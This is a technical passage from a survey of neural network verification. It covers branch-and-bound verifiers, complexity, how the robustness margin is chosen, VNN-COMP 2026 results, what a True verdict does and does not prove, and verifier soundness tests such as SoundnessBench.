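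*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through a small example that ends in a False verdict. The network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output must be at least −2.5. The first bound misses this requirement by 2.1, but the network meets the requirement at the input that gives this bound, so this is a false alarm. Splitting one ReLU produces two subproblems, and both give false alarms. Splitting again produces four subproblems, of which two are proved and one gives another false alarm. The fourth misses the requirement by 1.4 and contains a real counterexample, so the verifier stops and returns False.

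They propose visiting the subproblems that look worst first, which saves two visits in this example. On 690 problems with images of digits and small photographs, this was up to 80 times faster. It helps mostly when a counterexample exists, because a proof has to cover every subproblem whatever the order. Ren and colleagues speed up proofs by splitting several ReLUs at once to skip intermediate steps, which cut average times by 17 to 30 per cent.

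*Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes a tool that splits the input set and then shrinks each piece by removing inputs that cannot break the property. In the small network with δ = 0.15, y = 2·x2, so only values of x2 below 0.425 or above 0.575 can break the property, and a verifier can discard the middle three quarters of the square.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that Reluplex, the early verifier by Katz and colleagues, fits the same pattern, although it looks different. Reluplex assigns a trial value to every unit, repairs contradictory values one at a time, and splits a ReLU when repairs don't resolve the contradictions.

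### Why no exact method is always fast

Better bounds reduce the number of cases that a verifier visits, but the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method avoids exponential growth on every network. NP-complete means that a proposed solution is easy to check, and that a fast method for finding one would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

Katz and colleagues published the original proof, and Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired gaps in it in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. To show that solutions are easy to check, Katz and colleagues gave the checker a counterexample to run through the network, but they did not show that the counterexample could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead give the checker a list of which ReLUs are active. Fixing which ReLUs are active makes the network linear, so standard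 methods for linear problems can find a counterexample quickly.

For the other half of the proof, they build a network out of a logical formula. The formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses together. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute

not a = 1 − a

a or b or c = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

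The network adds the clauses' values, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true. Additional ReLUs check that each input is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the total can reach the number of clauses could also quickly solve Boolean satisfiability, a famously hard logic problem.

Sälzer and Lange show that one hidden layer and one output are enough for this. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) reaches the matching result for proofs that no violation exists. The problem becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. In practice, the difficulty depends on the unstable ReLUs. At ε = 0.1 the small network has none, so linear bounds settle it immediately.

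Verifiers can still do well on particular problems even though the worst case is hard. The SAT ReLU benchmark contains 100 networks built in this way from logical formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them in 2026.

### Verified, violated and unproven

MathWorks' software for MATLAB labels its results "verified", "violated" and "unproven", which don't exactly match True, False and Unknown. "Verified" means the software has proved that the network predicts the required class everywhere in the box. "Violated" means the network predicts some other class everywhere in the box, which can happen if the user enters the wrong label. If the network is right on part of the box and wrong on the rest, the property is False, but the software returns "unproven".

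MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* gives an example in which the intruder is 15,000 feet away, directly to the left, and the network advises a weak right turn. The noise is relative and affects only the two speeds, 954.6 and 1,050 feet per second. The result is "verified" at ±3 per cent noise but "unproven" at ±8 per cent, because the bounds at that level can't rule out "strong right" or "clear of conflict".

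The network is robust at 8 per cent. Splitting the intruder's speed range at 1,050 gives "verified" for both halves, and running α-CROWN on the whole range also gives "verified". The first method returned "unproven" because it was too coarse, and someone who read that as a failure would have rejected a good network.

At ±25 per cent even α-CROWN returns "unproven", this time because the property is false. A separate search from random starting points found a counterexample on its eighth attempt, in which the intruder flies at about 802 feet per second and the network advises "clear of conflict". In a workshop version of the example that MathWorks published in 2026, the same kind of search took 50 attempts. Stopping after ten would have left the result as "unproven", with no explanation.

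The network's behaviour in the counterexample is also reasonable, since such a slow intruder poses no threat. At this width, the property requires the same advice for situations that need different advice.

### When True comes from samples

Some tools, such as SobolBox, answer True without bounding the output over the whole input set. *BoxRL-NNV* (2025) describes another, which estimates the lowest and highest outputs and returns "holds" if no output between those estimates would violate the property.

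SobolBox's estimates can be accurate when the network has few inputs. On two competition benchmarks with two and four inputs, it settled all 92 problems, and its counts of True and False matched those of α,β-CROWN. On MetaRoom, with 5,376 inputs, it found four of the six known counterexamples and returned no True verdicts. Its estimates come with no stated probability of error, and the competition penalised it for two wrong answers.

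NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, normally computes guaranteed bounds, but it also has a mode for large networks based on conformal prediction. This statistical technique uses a random sample to calculate a range that should contain a chosen share of future outputs. A property can be False even when that share is high. In the small network, if noise is spread evenly over the square, outputs are spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.2. With δ = 0.19, it would be correct to say that 95 per cent of inputs give acceptable outputs, but the property would still be False because (1.0, 0.6) is a counterexample.

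n2v, the successor to NNV, offers a similar mode. The answer "unsat" doesn't reveal which method produced it, so users of either tool need to check the settings before treating a True verdict as a proof.

### What verifiers solve now

α,β-CROWN's 3,164 verdicts at VNN-COMP 2026 cover 94 per cent of the 3,373 problems in the main track. They include all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds each. When Katz and colleagues introduced these properties, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

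The undecided problems are concentrated in a few places, as this selection of α,β-CROWN's results shows.

| Benchmark | Problems | True | False | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (boxes around paraphrases) | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA (digits and small photographs) | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
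| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Five benchmarks of image classifiers (CORA, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, the vision transformers and certified training) account for 190 of the 209 undecided problems. Size alone doesn't explain this, because VGGNet-16 has 138 million parameters, far more than the transformers, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties allow only a few pixels to change, which probably leaves most ReLUs stable.

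ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, returned True for all 200 transformer problems, including the 77 that α,β-CROWN did not settle. No tool found a counterexample to any of them. But ACT settled only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, so its result on the transformers is surprising and worth checking independently.

The overall figure of 94 per cent is a poor guide to how a verifier would do on a new network. The safeNLP problems raise the figure because they make up almost a third of the total and all of them are now solvable. The CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and transformer benchmarks lower it because their designers removed the problems that a basic form of CROWN could prove. SuperSimple therefore proved none of the CIFAR-100 problems, though it found all 33 known counterexamples.

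A larger experiment behind the certified-training benchmark better indicates how often a verifier times out on ordinary test images. Its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Overall, 5 per cent of the 60,000 runs timed out, and the rate for single networks ranged from 1.3 to 14.3 per cent. These networks were trained to be provably robust, so ordinary ones of the same size would probably time out more often.

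The runner-up, vibecheck, decided 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines known techniques, including linear bounds, adjustable slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor, though one part of its search may be new. α,β-CROWN builds on research papers going back to 2018, so an AI tool can now reproduce most of the field's practical progress in a couple of months.

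## How large the noise margin should be

The verdict on a robustness property depends heavily on the noise margin ε. A classifier that scores the correct class clearly above the others on the reference input passes at some small ε, and every useful network fails at a large enough ε. No formula gives the right value between these extremes, because it depends on what the proof is for. People base ε on sensor errors, what the eye can see, the radius used in training, the distance between classes, or earlier papers, and these can give very different values. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, published values range from 1/255 to 32/255.

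### Errors the sensor can make

If the property is about sensor noise, the sensor's measured errors are the best basis for ε. Suppose tests on the small network's two sensors show normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. A margin of 0.1 is then about 3.3 standard deviations, and both errors fall within it about 99.8 per cent of the time.

The more inputs a network has, the less likely a given margin is to cover the errors in all of them. If an image has 784 pixels with independent errors of this size, the chance that every pixel stays within 0.1 is about one half. Raising that chance back to 99.8 per cent takes a margin of about 0.14. A True verdict at 0.1 would still be correct, but about half of the noisy images would lie outside the box it covers.

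Aviation seems a natural place to look for agreed margins, because a regulator has to approve the system. In a joint project on formal methods for machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace verified the stability, robustness and monotonicity of a network that estimates a component's remaining life (Cofer, 2023). EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023) lists as the main challenge that the tools need further development before they can handle large models. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness. A standard for every kind of neural network can hardly prescribe a margin for one sensor, so the engineer still has to choose it.

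Round percentages are common. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024), a talk on networks that stand in for other models, illustrates local stability with a 5 per cent relative margin on the inputs. The Collins benchmark varies its margin from 5 to 40 per cent. A range that wide helps find where a network starts to fail, but it probably doesn't match the noise in any one sensor.

### Changes nobody would notice

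For images, people often argue that a change too small for a person to see should not affect the network's answer. This makes sense if the concern is an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, but turning it into a noise margin is harder because visibility depends on the pattern of a change as well as its size. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites an example in which a change of 16/255 makes a picture of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. A random change of the same size means nothing to a viewer.

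The argument also has no obvious equivalent for inputs such as speeds or voltages. Even for cameras, it can exclude disturbances that the network should handle, such as a raindrop on the lens, which is easy to see.

### The radius used in training

Designers train many networks on images altered within a chosen radius, then verify them at the same radius. This tests whether the training worked, but not whether the radius suits the application. The radius also has a large effect on the network itself. Ladner and colleagues list networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10 at two radii. The one trained at 2/255 classifies 83.5 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, and the verifier proved 66.0 per cent both correct and robust at that radius. For 8/255 the figures are 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Choosing 8/255 as a precaution may therefore lower accuracy by 26 percentage points to protect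 against noise that never occurs in the application.

The best radius for training can also differ from the radius that matters in deployment. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on two-dimensional points with various amounts of random noise. Training with noise of up to 0.007 gave the best accuracy on clean data and on data with noise below that level. At high test noise levels, the best training noise was no larger than the test noise.

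### Convention

Researchers often choose a margin because earlier papers used it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which looks for small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour, takes its values of the margin ε from earlier verification work or from trial and error. If ε is too small, the results are trivial, and if it is too large, the altered images become unrealistic. The paper has a firmer basis for its output tolerance on a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The tolerance of 0.92 equals the network's typical error (the root mean squared error) on ordinary data.

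Using a conventional noise margin makes results comparable. Two verifiers tested at 2/255 on the same images perform the same task, regardless of what that margin represents in practice. However, the conventional value is not evidence that the network is safe to use.

### The distance between classes

The data set puts an upper limit on ε. As noted earlier, no network can be robust at two inputs a and b that have different labels and are less than 2ε apart. Their midpoint

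m = (a + b)/2

is then less than ε from each of them, so it would need both labels. For example, if (1.0, 0.5) and (1.0, 0.66) belong to different classes, a margin of 0.1 puts (1.0, 0.58) in both boxes. At least one of the two properties must be False, and no amount of retraining will help.

If sensor noise can give two situations that call for different responses the same reading, the network lacks the information to tell them apart. The remedy is a better sensor or an additional one.

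*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves, conversely, that if the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. After a change smaller than r, it is less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the answer stays the same.

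They also measured the distances in four image data sets, using the largest change in any single value (L∞) on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is half the distance between the closest pair of training images with different labels.

| Data set | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes | Largest ε without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.11 |
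| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.05 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.09 |

The usual margins are all below the limit, so overlapping boxes do not explain why robust networks tend to be less accurate. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the training methods. A few faulty images are exceptions to the limit. SVHN contains a duplicated image with more than one label, which rules out robustness at both copies for any ε, and the figure of 0.094 excludes it. Siedel and colleagues get the same result for CIFAR-10, a limit of 27/255, and propose testing classifiers at this noise level, since any accuracy lost below it is avoidable in principle.

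A margin within these limits is not necessarily safe. Under L∞, two CIFAR-10 images count as far apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs a lot. The measurements also cover only the images in the data set, and adding more images can reduce the distance between the closest pair but not increase it. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can lie closer to a member of another class than to members of its own, even when the classes are well separated. *OCCAM* (2024) finds clear separation in Tiny ImageNet too, but partly by comparing features that other networks extract from the images, and a distance between features does not translate into a margin on pixels.

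### When the correct label changes inside the box

A margin can also be so large that the box contains inputs whose correct label differs from that of x0. A proof that the network satisfies the property is then also a proof that it misclassifies those inputs. In the extreme case where pixels range from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, every image's box contains the same uniform grey image, so a network can satisfy the property for images of only one class.

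Tramèr and colleagues showed that the problem starts at much smaller margins. They looked for changes to images of digits that stayed within the margin but altered what a person sees. For each image, they searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations. One of them also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new label.

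| ε | Automated changes that succeeded | Changes by hand that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They ran the altered images through a network proven to keep the correct label on 87 per cent of test images under any change up to 0.4. On the 50 images altered by hand at that margin, the network's answers matched people's labels only 12 per cent of the time. On 100 images altered automatically, its answers matched the original labels 96 per cent of the time and people's labels 63 per cent. The proof was mathematically correct, but the property required the network to give the same label despite differences that people use to tell digits apart.

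These results also show that class separation is a weak guide to the margin. People changed their answer for about a fifth of the automated alterations at 0.3, even though this is less than half the distance between the closest digits of different classes, which is 0.37. A margin of 0.3 can therefore include recognisable digits of another class that are not in the data set. A network that satisfies the property would misclassify those digits but could still score well on test images, because the test set contains no such examples.

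Tramèr and colleagues suggest that robustness within any fixed distance may be the wrong goal. A distance that always matched human judgement would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, since one could use it to classify any image by finding the nearest labelled neighbour. They also found that training for robustness at small margins made networks more likely to miss the altered digits at 0.3 and above. This is a reason not to rely on such training alone, but small margins are still useful because a proof at 0.05 rules out real errors if the labels don't change within that distance.

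For photographs, early evidence came from larger margins. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and note that others were training networks to resist changes of 32/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found a milder version of the problem in the standard CIFAR-10 robustness test. They predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90 per cent however large the networks become. In a small study, they showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90 per cent because some attacked images no longer fit their original label. If that estimate is right, a network could get a perfect score on this test only by giving some images labels that no longer fit them.

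One way to check ε is to generate inputs at the edge of the box, especially ones altered towards another class, and ask someone who knows the task to label them. If any label differs from the reference input's, ε is too large for that input. The same check works for physical measurements, and would have shown that the ±25 per cent margin in the MathWorks example was too wide.

### Margins chosen to make a benchmark hard

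Benchmark designers instead want problems that separate good verifiers from poor ones, so they avoid margins at which every tool succeeds or every tool times out. Ladner and colleagues describe several ways to do this.

The vision transformer benchmark uses ε = 1/255. Its designers attacked each CIFAR-10 image from 1,000 starting points and dropped those for which they found a counterexample. They also dropped images that a basic proof method could settle, then drew 100 of the remaining images for each of two networks. Because the easily attacked images are gone, a verifier will return few False verdicts, if any. This makes the networks look extremely robust, although they misclassify about 40 per cent of ordinary test images without added noise.

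In the electrical grid benchmark, ml4acopf, the designers tuned the noise and threshold to resist a simple attack. If such an attack finds no violations, that is therefore not evidence that the network stays within the grid's limits.

The certified-training benchmark sets ε to each network's training radius. For each network, the benchmark's designer drew ten of the 10,000 tested images by solving time: two that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that timed out. Timeouts therefore make up 30 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 5 per cent of all the runs.

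The traffic-sign benchmark tests nine images, three per network, each at noise margins of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. The 45 resulting problems are not independent. A counterexample within a margin of 1 also breaks the property at the four larger margins, so one fragile image can add five False verdicts to the total.

Researchers often tune ε separately for each image. To build their 690 problems, Zhang and colleagues searched between 0 and 16/255, lowering ε when the property was violated and raising it when the property held, while tracking how many subproblems the verifier had to explore. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) uses a similar search to find values at which the answer is not obvious. The margins it selects depend partly on which problems the solver can finish within the time limit, so a faster solver could produce a different test set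 for the same network.

All of this is reasonable for comparing tools, but the share of True verdicts on such a benchmark can be higher or lower than the share of ordinary inputs at which the network is robust, depending on what the designers removed. Anyone quoting a result should give ε with its norm and scale, and explain how the inputs were selected. The figure of 66.0 per cent at 2/255 is easier to interpret because it covers 10,000 test images with none filtered out.

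### Computing the critical ε

An engineer can compute the critical ε, the largest margin at which the property still holds for a given reference input, instead of fixing ε in advance. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, favour this approach because choosing a fixed ε requires an expert in the application. They propose choosing an acceptable share of failing inputs and deriving the margin from the critical values of many inputs. This is a good way to compare networks, but someone who wants to use one still has to know whether the sensor's errors are smaller than the margin the network tolerates.

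The usual method is binary search. The search starts with a margin known to be safe, such as 0, and one known to be too large, and tests the value halfway between. Each query halves the gap, because the halfway value replaces the lower end if the verdict is True and the upper end if it is False.

The search is valid because a larger box contains every smaller box around the same reference input. A proof for the larger box also covers the smaller one, and a counterexample in the smaller box also lies in the larger one. As ε grows, the verdict can therefore change only once, from True to False.

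This argument assumes that the output requirement stays the same. If the tolerance grows with the margin, the verdict can change back from False to True, and a binary search could miss the change. For example, the output of the earlier one-input network rises from 0 to 0.2 as x goes from 0 to 0.01 and then stays level. With δ = 2ε, the property is False at ε = 0.01, where the output changes by 0.2 and the tolerance is 0.02. At ε = 0.1, the output still changes by 0.2, but the tolerance is now 0.2, so the property is True.

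For the small network with a fixed tolerance δ, the critical ε can be calculated by hand. As long as ε is at most 0.25, the output range is 1 ± 2ε, so the property holds exactly when 2ε ≤ δ, and the critical ε is δ/2. Interval arithmetic gives the wider range 1 ± 4ε, so it can certify the property only up to ε = δ/4. With δ = 0.25, the critical ε is 0.125 and interval arithmetic can certify up to 0.0625. Starting from the range 0 to 0.3, the first four queries of each search are as follows.

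| Query | Complete verifier | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε = 0.15: False | ε = 0.15: Unknown |
| 2 | ε = 0.075: True | ε = 0.075: Unknown |
| 3 | ε = 0.1125: True | ε = 0.0375: True |
| 4 | ε = 0.13125: False | ε = 0.05625: True |

The complete verifier shows that the critical ε lies between 0.1125 and 0.13125. Interval arithmetic shows only that it is at least 0.05625. When interval arithmetic returns Unknown, the search tries a smaller ε, but that verdict does not show that the property fails at the larger one.

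The loss is similar in a real network. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran the search with both a complete and an incomplete method on a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 30 units. The incomplete method certified nothing for some inputs and between 44 and 100 per cent of the exact value for the rest. It took less than a second per query, against 11 seconds for the complete method. Searching from 0.256 down to a precision of 0.001 takes about nine queries, or more than a minute and a half per image with the complete method. On a larger network, the complete method had produced no answer after several days.

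Liu and colleagues also found that correctly classified inputs tended to have a much larger critical ε than misclassified ones. On the larger network, rejecting every input whose certified margin was below 0.01 would have removed 75 per cent of the misclassified digits and only 3 per cent of the correct ones.

Even a complete verifier usually cannot find the critical ε exactly, because queries take longest near the margin where the verdict changes. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a search that first tries 20 margins between 0.001 and 0.4, then closes in from both sides in steps of 0.002 until a query times out. Even with an hour allowed for each query, many timed out between the True and False verdicts. An accurate report therefore gives both the largest margin proved and the smallest margin with a counterexample.

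### Reusing work between queries

The queries in a binary search differ only in the size of the box, but verifiers normally start each one from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse some results from earlier queries. When the verifier shows that a combination of active and inactive ReLUs contains no counterexample, it records that combination as a conflict, and later queries with smaller boxes can skip it.

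A query may use only conflicts from larger margins, as the small network shows. At ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.62, the case x1 < x2, in which h2 outputs zero, contains no counterexample. Every smaller box lies inside this one, so the case contains none there either. At ε = 0.4, however, the input (0.8, 0.9) belongs to the same case and gives y = 1.7, which is above the permitted 1.62.

Their search also makes better use of counterexamples. If the query at ε = 0.15 in the table returns the input (1.0, 0.63), where y = 1.26, the property must also fail at a margin of 0.13, so the upper end can drop to 0.13 instead of 0.15.

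Elsaleh and colleagues added conflict reuse to the verifier Marabou and searched for the critical ε for each of 1,000 digit images, to a precision of 0.001. The average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35 times. Their headline figure of 1.9 comes from a different task, in which the verifier splits a box into ever smaller pieces. The gain is probably modest because a binary search can never reuse conflicts from a True verdict, since every later query has a larger margin. The search reached the required precision within the time limit for 185 images, up from 160, which still left more than 800 unfinished.

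## What a True verdict establishes

A True verdict is a statement about one network, one input set and one range of outputs. For the small network with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.25, it reads:

for every (x1, x2) with 0.9 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.1 and 0.4 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.6, 0.75 ≤ y ≤ 1.25

If the verifier is right, the property holds at every point of the square, whether the errors are random, systematic or chosen by an attacker who knows every weight. A new attack method can't find a violation there either, because none exists.

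A True verdict also applies only to the network file that the verifier read. It doesn't cover a retrained version of the network, even one that does better on test data. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this file is a translation of the trained network into ONNX. The verdict applies to the original network only if the translation is faithful.

### What the proof leaves open

The reference output may be wrong. If a network classifies a stop sign as a yield sign and the property requires it to keep its own prediction, a True verdict shows only that the network makes this mistake reliably. Even when the reference output is right, a large box can contain inputs that need a different answer, like the altered digits.

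The proof also doesn't constrain the network outside the box. Add one unit to the small network:

y = h1 − h2 + 1000 · ReLU(x1 − 1.1)

Inside the square, x1 never exceeds 1.1, so the new unit outputs zero and both networks return the same values. Any correct proof about one network's outputs in the square therefore also holds for the other. At (1.2, 0.5), just outside the square, the original network returns 1.0 and the new one returns 101.

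Other kinds of disturbance usually produce inputs outside the box. If the second sensor fails and reads zero, the small network receives (1.0, 0) and returns 0. Similarly, a proof for slight changes in brightness does not cover a turned camera or a slanted digit. Some disturbances change the network instead of its inputs. If a memory fault raises the weight of x2 in h1 from 1 to 1.3, the output becomes 2.3·x2 and reaches 1.38 inside the square. According to Ladner and colleagues, the latest version of NNV can analyse changes to the weights, but this requires a separate property.

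A network can also be robust but useless. For example, a network whose output is constant passes every stability test. The safeNLP benchmark has a similar weakness, because a network that always answers "positive" would satisfy all its properties. A chatbot that relied on such a network would treat every message as a question about whether it is a machine. Satisfying these properties is therefore meaningful only if the network also recognises negative sentences.

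Finally, the proof covers only the network, not the system around it. The steering example assumed that the vehicle stays in its lane if the angle is within 0.6 degrees of the correct one, and the verifier doesn't check that assumption. If engineers measured that tolerance on a dry road, an angle within the proven range could still take the vehicle out of its lane on ice.

In a control system, each output affects the next input, so a bound on a single steering command does not show where the vehicle will be after a minute. Some benchmarks therefore join the network to a model of the system it controls. One of them, cersyve, covers a bounded range of states, such as positions and speeds, for each control task. Its properties require that every state the network certifies as safe respects the safety limits, and that the system never moves from a certified state to an uncertified one. In 2026,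 α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of the benchmark's problems, six as True and six as False.

Such a proof depends on the model of the system. Another benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, tests whether a controller keeps a drone stable, using a second neural network trained to approximate the physics of the drone's motion. α,β-CROWN returned True for 68 of the 80 problems, and those proofs hold for the approximation. Applying them to the real drone also requires showing that it moves in nearly the same way.

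### Inputs that no box contains

A more basic objection is that boxes around known inputs contain hardly any of the inputs a network will receive in use. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, call the usual approach "data as specification". They found that the regions verifiers can certify around reference inputs are too small to cover the inputs in a test set.

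For example, with handwritten digits and ε = 0.1, a new image falls inside an existing box only if each of its 784 pixels is within 0.1 of the same pixel in the reference image. Writing the same digit with a slightly thicker stroke turns some pixels at its edge from black to white, a change of 1, so the boxes contain noisy copies of known images and almost no new ones.

Geng and colleagues propose describing the input set by what happens inside the network. An activation pattern is a list of which units are active and which output zero. For the small network, let h1 and h2 be the logits of two classes, and take the pattern in which h1 is active and h2 is not. It covers every input with

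x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 ≤ x2

For all these inputs, h1 is positive and h2 is zero, so the network predicts the first class. The proof covers an unbounded wedge of inputs, including (1.0, 2.0) and (−3, 50), and requires no reference input or ε.

For a larger network, Geng and colleagues use simple statistics to find a pattern that most images of a class share. A verifier then tries to prove that every input with this pattern gets that class. They report that their patterns cover 84 per cent of the MNIST digits. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls data as specification "extremely overfitted". It looks for patterns that fix as few units as possible, because a pattern with fewer conditions covers more inputs.

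This improves coverage but changes what the proof means. An activation pattern comes from the network under test, so it can reflect that network's mistakes. If the network misclassifies some 4s as 9s, those 4s probably activate the units typical of 9s. The verifier may then prove that the network classifies every input with this pattern as a 9, including those 4s. According to *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, data covered by a verified pattern "provably belongs to the corresponding class", but the proof shows only that the network assigns it to that class.

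A noise margin means the same thing for every network, so an engineer can set it from a sensor's data sheet and apply it to any candidate. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) draws a similar contrast for properties of networks in computer systems, which it generates from existing algorithms that do the same job. These properties can apply to networks besides the one under test, and experts can check whether they make sense, which is hard to do with a list of active units.

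Verified boxes show that a property holds under bounded noise around known inputs, but, as Geng and colleagues point out, they prove nothing about inputs outside the boxes. Cordeiro and colleagues note that such boxes are also the most common way to approximate the set of inputs a network will encounter in practice.

Verification can also cover new inputs. If a network has only a few input variables, a property can span their whole range, as in cersyve. Otherwise, the system can build a box around each input as it arrives, an approach that Liu and colleagues tested on digits. If a sensor is accurate to within ε, a True verdict for the box around its reading shows that the network would also give an acceptable answer for the true value. Checking inputs as they arrive requires a fast method, and a complete verifier may need minutes for each one. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under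 Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes a check that takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor and applies it to a test set of 500,000 examples.

### When the verifier is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the verifier's proof is correct. Verifiers are complicated programs, and a bug can make one return True for a property that is false. Such errors are hard to notice because a True verdict, unlike a counterexample, normally comes with no evidence that the user can check.

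The competition looks for errors by comparing tools, which works only if one of them finds a counterexample. In 2023 Marabou returned True for every problem in the vision transformer benchmark, and no other entrant could refute any of its answers. The organisers later found the results unsound because of problems with an external solver Marabou used. The reliance on counterexamples also makes ACT's 200 True verdicts on the same benchmark in 2026 hard to judge. The benchmark's designers warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers because so few counterexamples were left in.

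Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *SoundnessBench* by training networks to contain hidden counterexamples. They generated random inputs and randomly assigned each to one of two classes. For half of the inputs, they chose a point near a corner of the surrounding box and trained the network to misclassify it. They planted no counterexamples for the other half, so that developers could not assume that every property was false.

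Hiding the planted points was the difficult part. If a verifier's initial search finds the counterexample, the proof method never runs and bugs in that method go undetected. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained the networks to resist attacks everywhere else in the box. They also stopped pushing a planted point towards the wrong class once that class led by 0.01, because a larger error was easier to find. Each round of training used up to 300 recent attacks on every input, since training only on the newest one tended to undo earlier progress.

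They then attacked each network with PGD from 1,000 starting points, taking 5,000 steps from each, and with a collection of other attacks. Of the 260 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, 206 survived. The regions around them are tiny. In one network with ε = 0.5, the nearest correctly classified input was on average 0.00026 away. The networks are small, with 10 to 75 inputs, because a test can't expose a verifier's bugs if the verifier runs out of time.

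Three verifiers returned True for properties that the hidden counterexamples break. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, when splitting ReLUs, each returned these wrong verdicts on 10 of the 20 problems with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of values with its average. The 2023 version of Marabou did so on 19 of the 20 transformer problems and on 10 of the 18 problems that used tanh, a smooth activation function.

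α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. It assumed that each patch in average pooling starts where the previous one ends. In these networks the patches were spaced differently, and the library computed wrong bounds without any warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in its interaction with the solver Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

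Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence for a True verdict when they share code, and SuperSimple also uses auto_LiRPA. A tool that computes its bounds independently would provide a better check.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims in this test, but neither could process the transformers. PyRAT also proved fewer of the ordinary properties. On the simplest image networks it proved 25 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for α,β-CROWN. A tool that proves fewer properties has fewer chances to make a false claim, which partly explains PyRAT's result.

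### Problems with known answers

The networks in the SAT ReLU benchmark encode 100 logical formulas, and the benchmark's designer knew in advance that 50 were satisfiable and 50 were not. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true, in which case the corresponding property is False. Otherwise the property is True. Because the benchmark includes both kinds of property, it can expose false counterexamples as well as false proofs.

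SoundnessBench gives certainty only about properties with a planted counterexample. Its other properties may be true, or they may have counterexamples that no attack has found. But it covers more kinds of network than SAT ReLU, whose networks all have a single hidden layer of ReLUs and so could not have exposed the bug in average pooling. A verifier that passes either benchmark may still be unsound on other problems.

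Several tools received penalties on these and other benchmarks at VNN-COMP 2026. Ladner and colleagues count the penalties together under the heading "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample.

| Tool | Penalties | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
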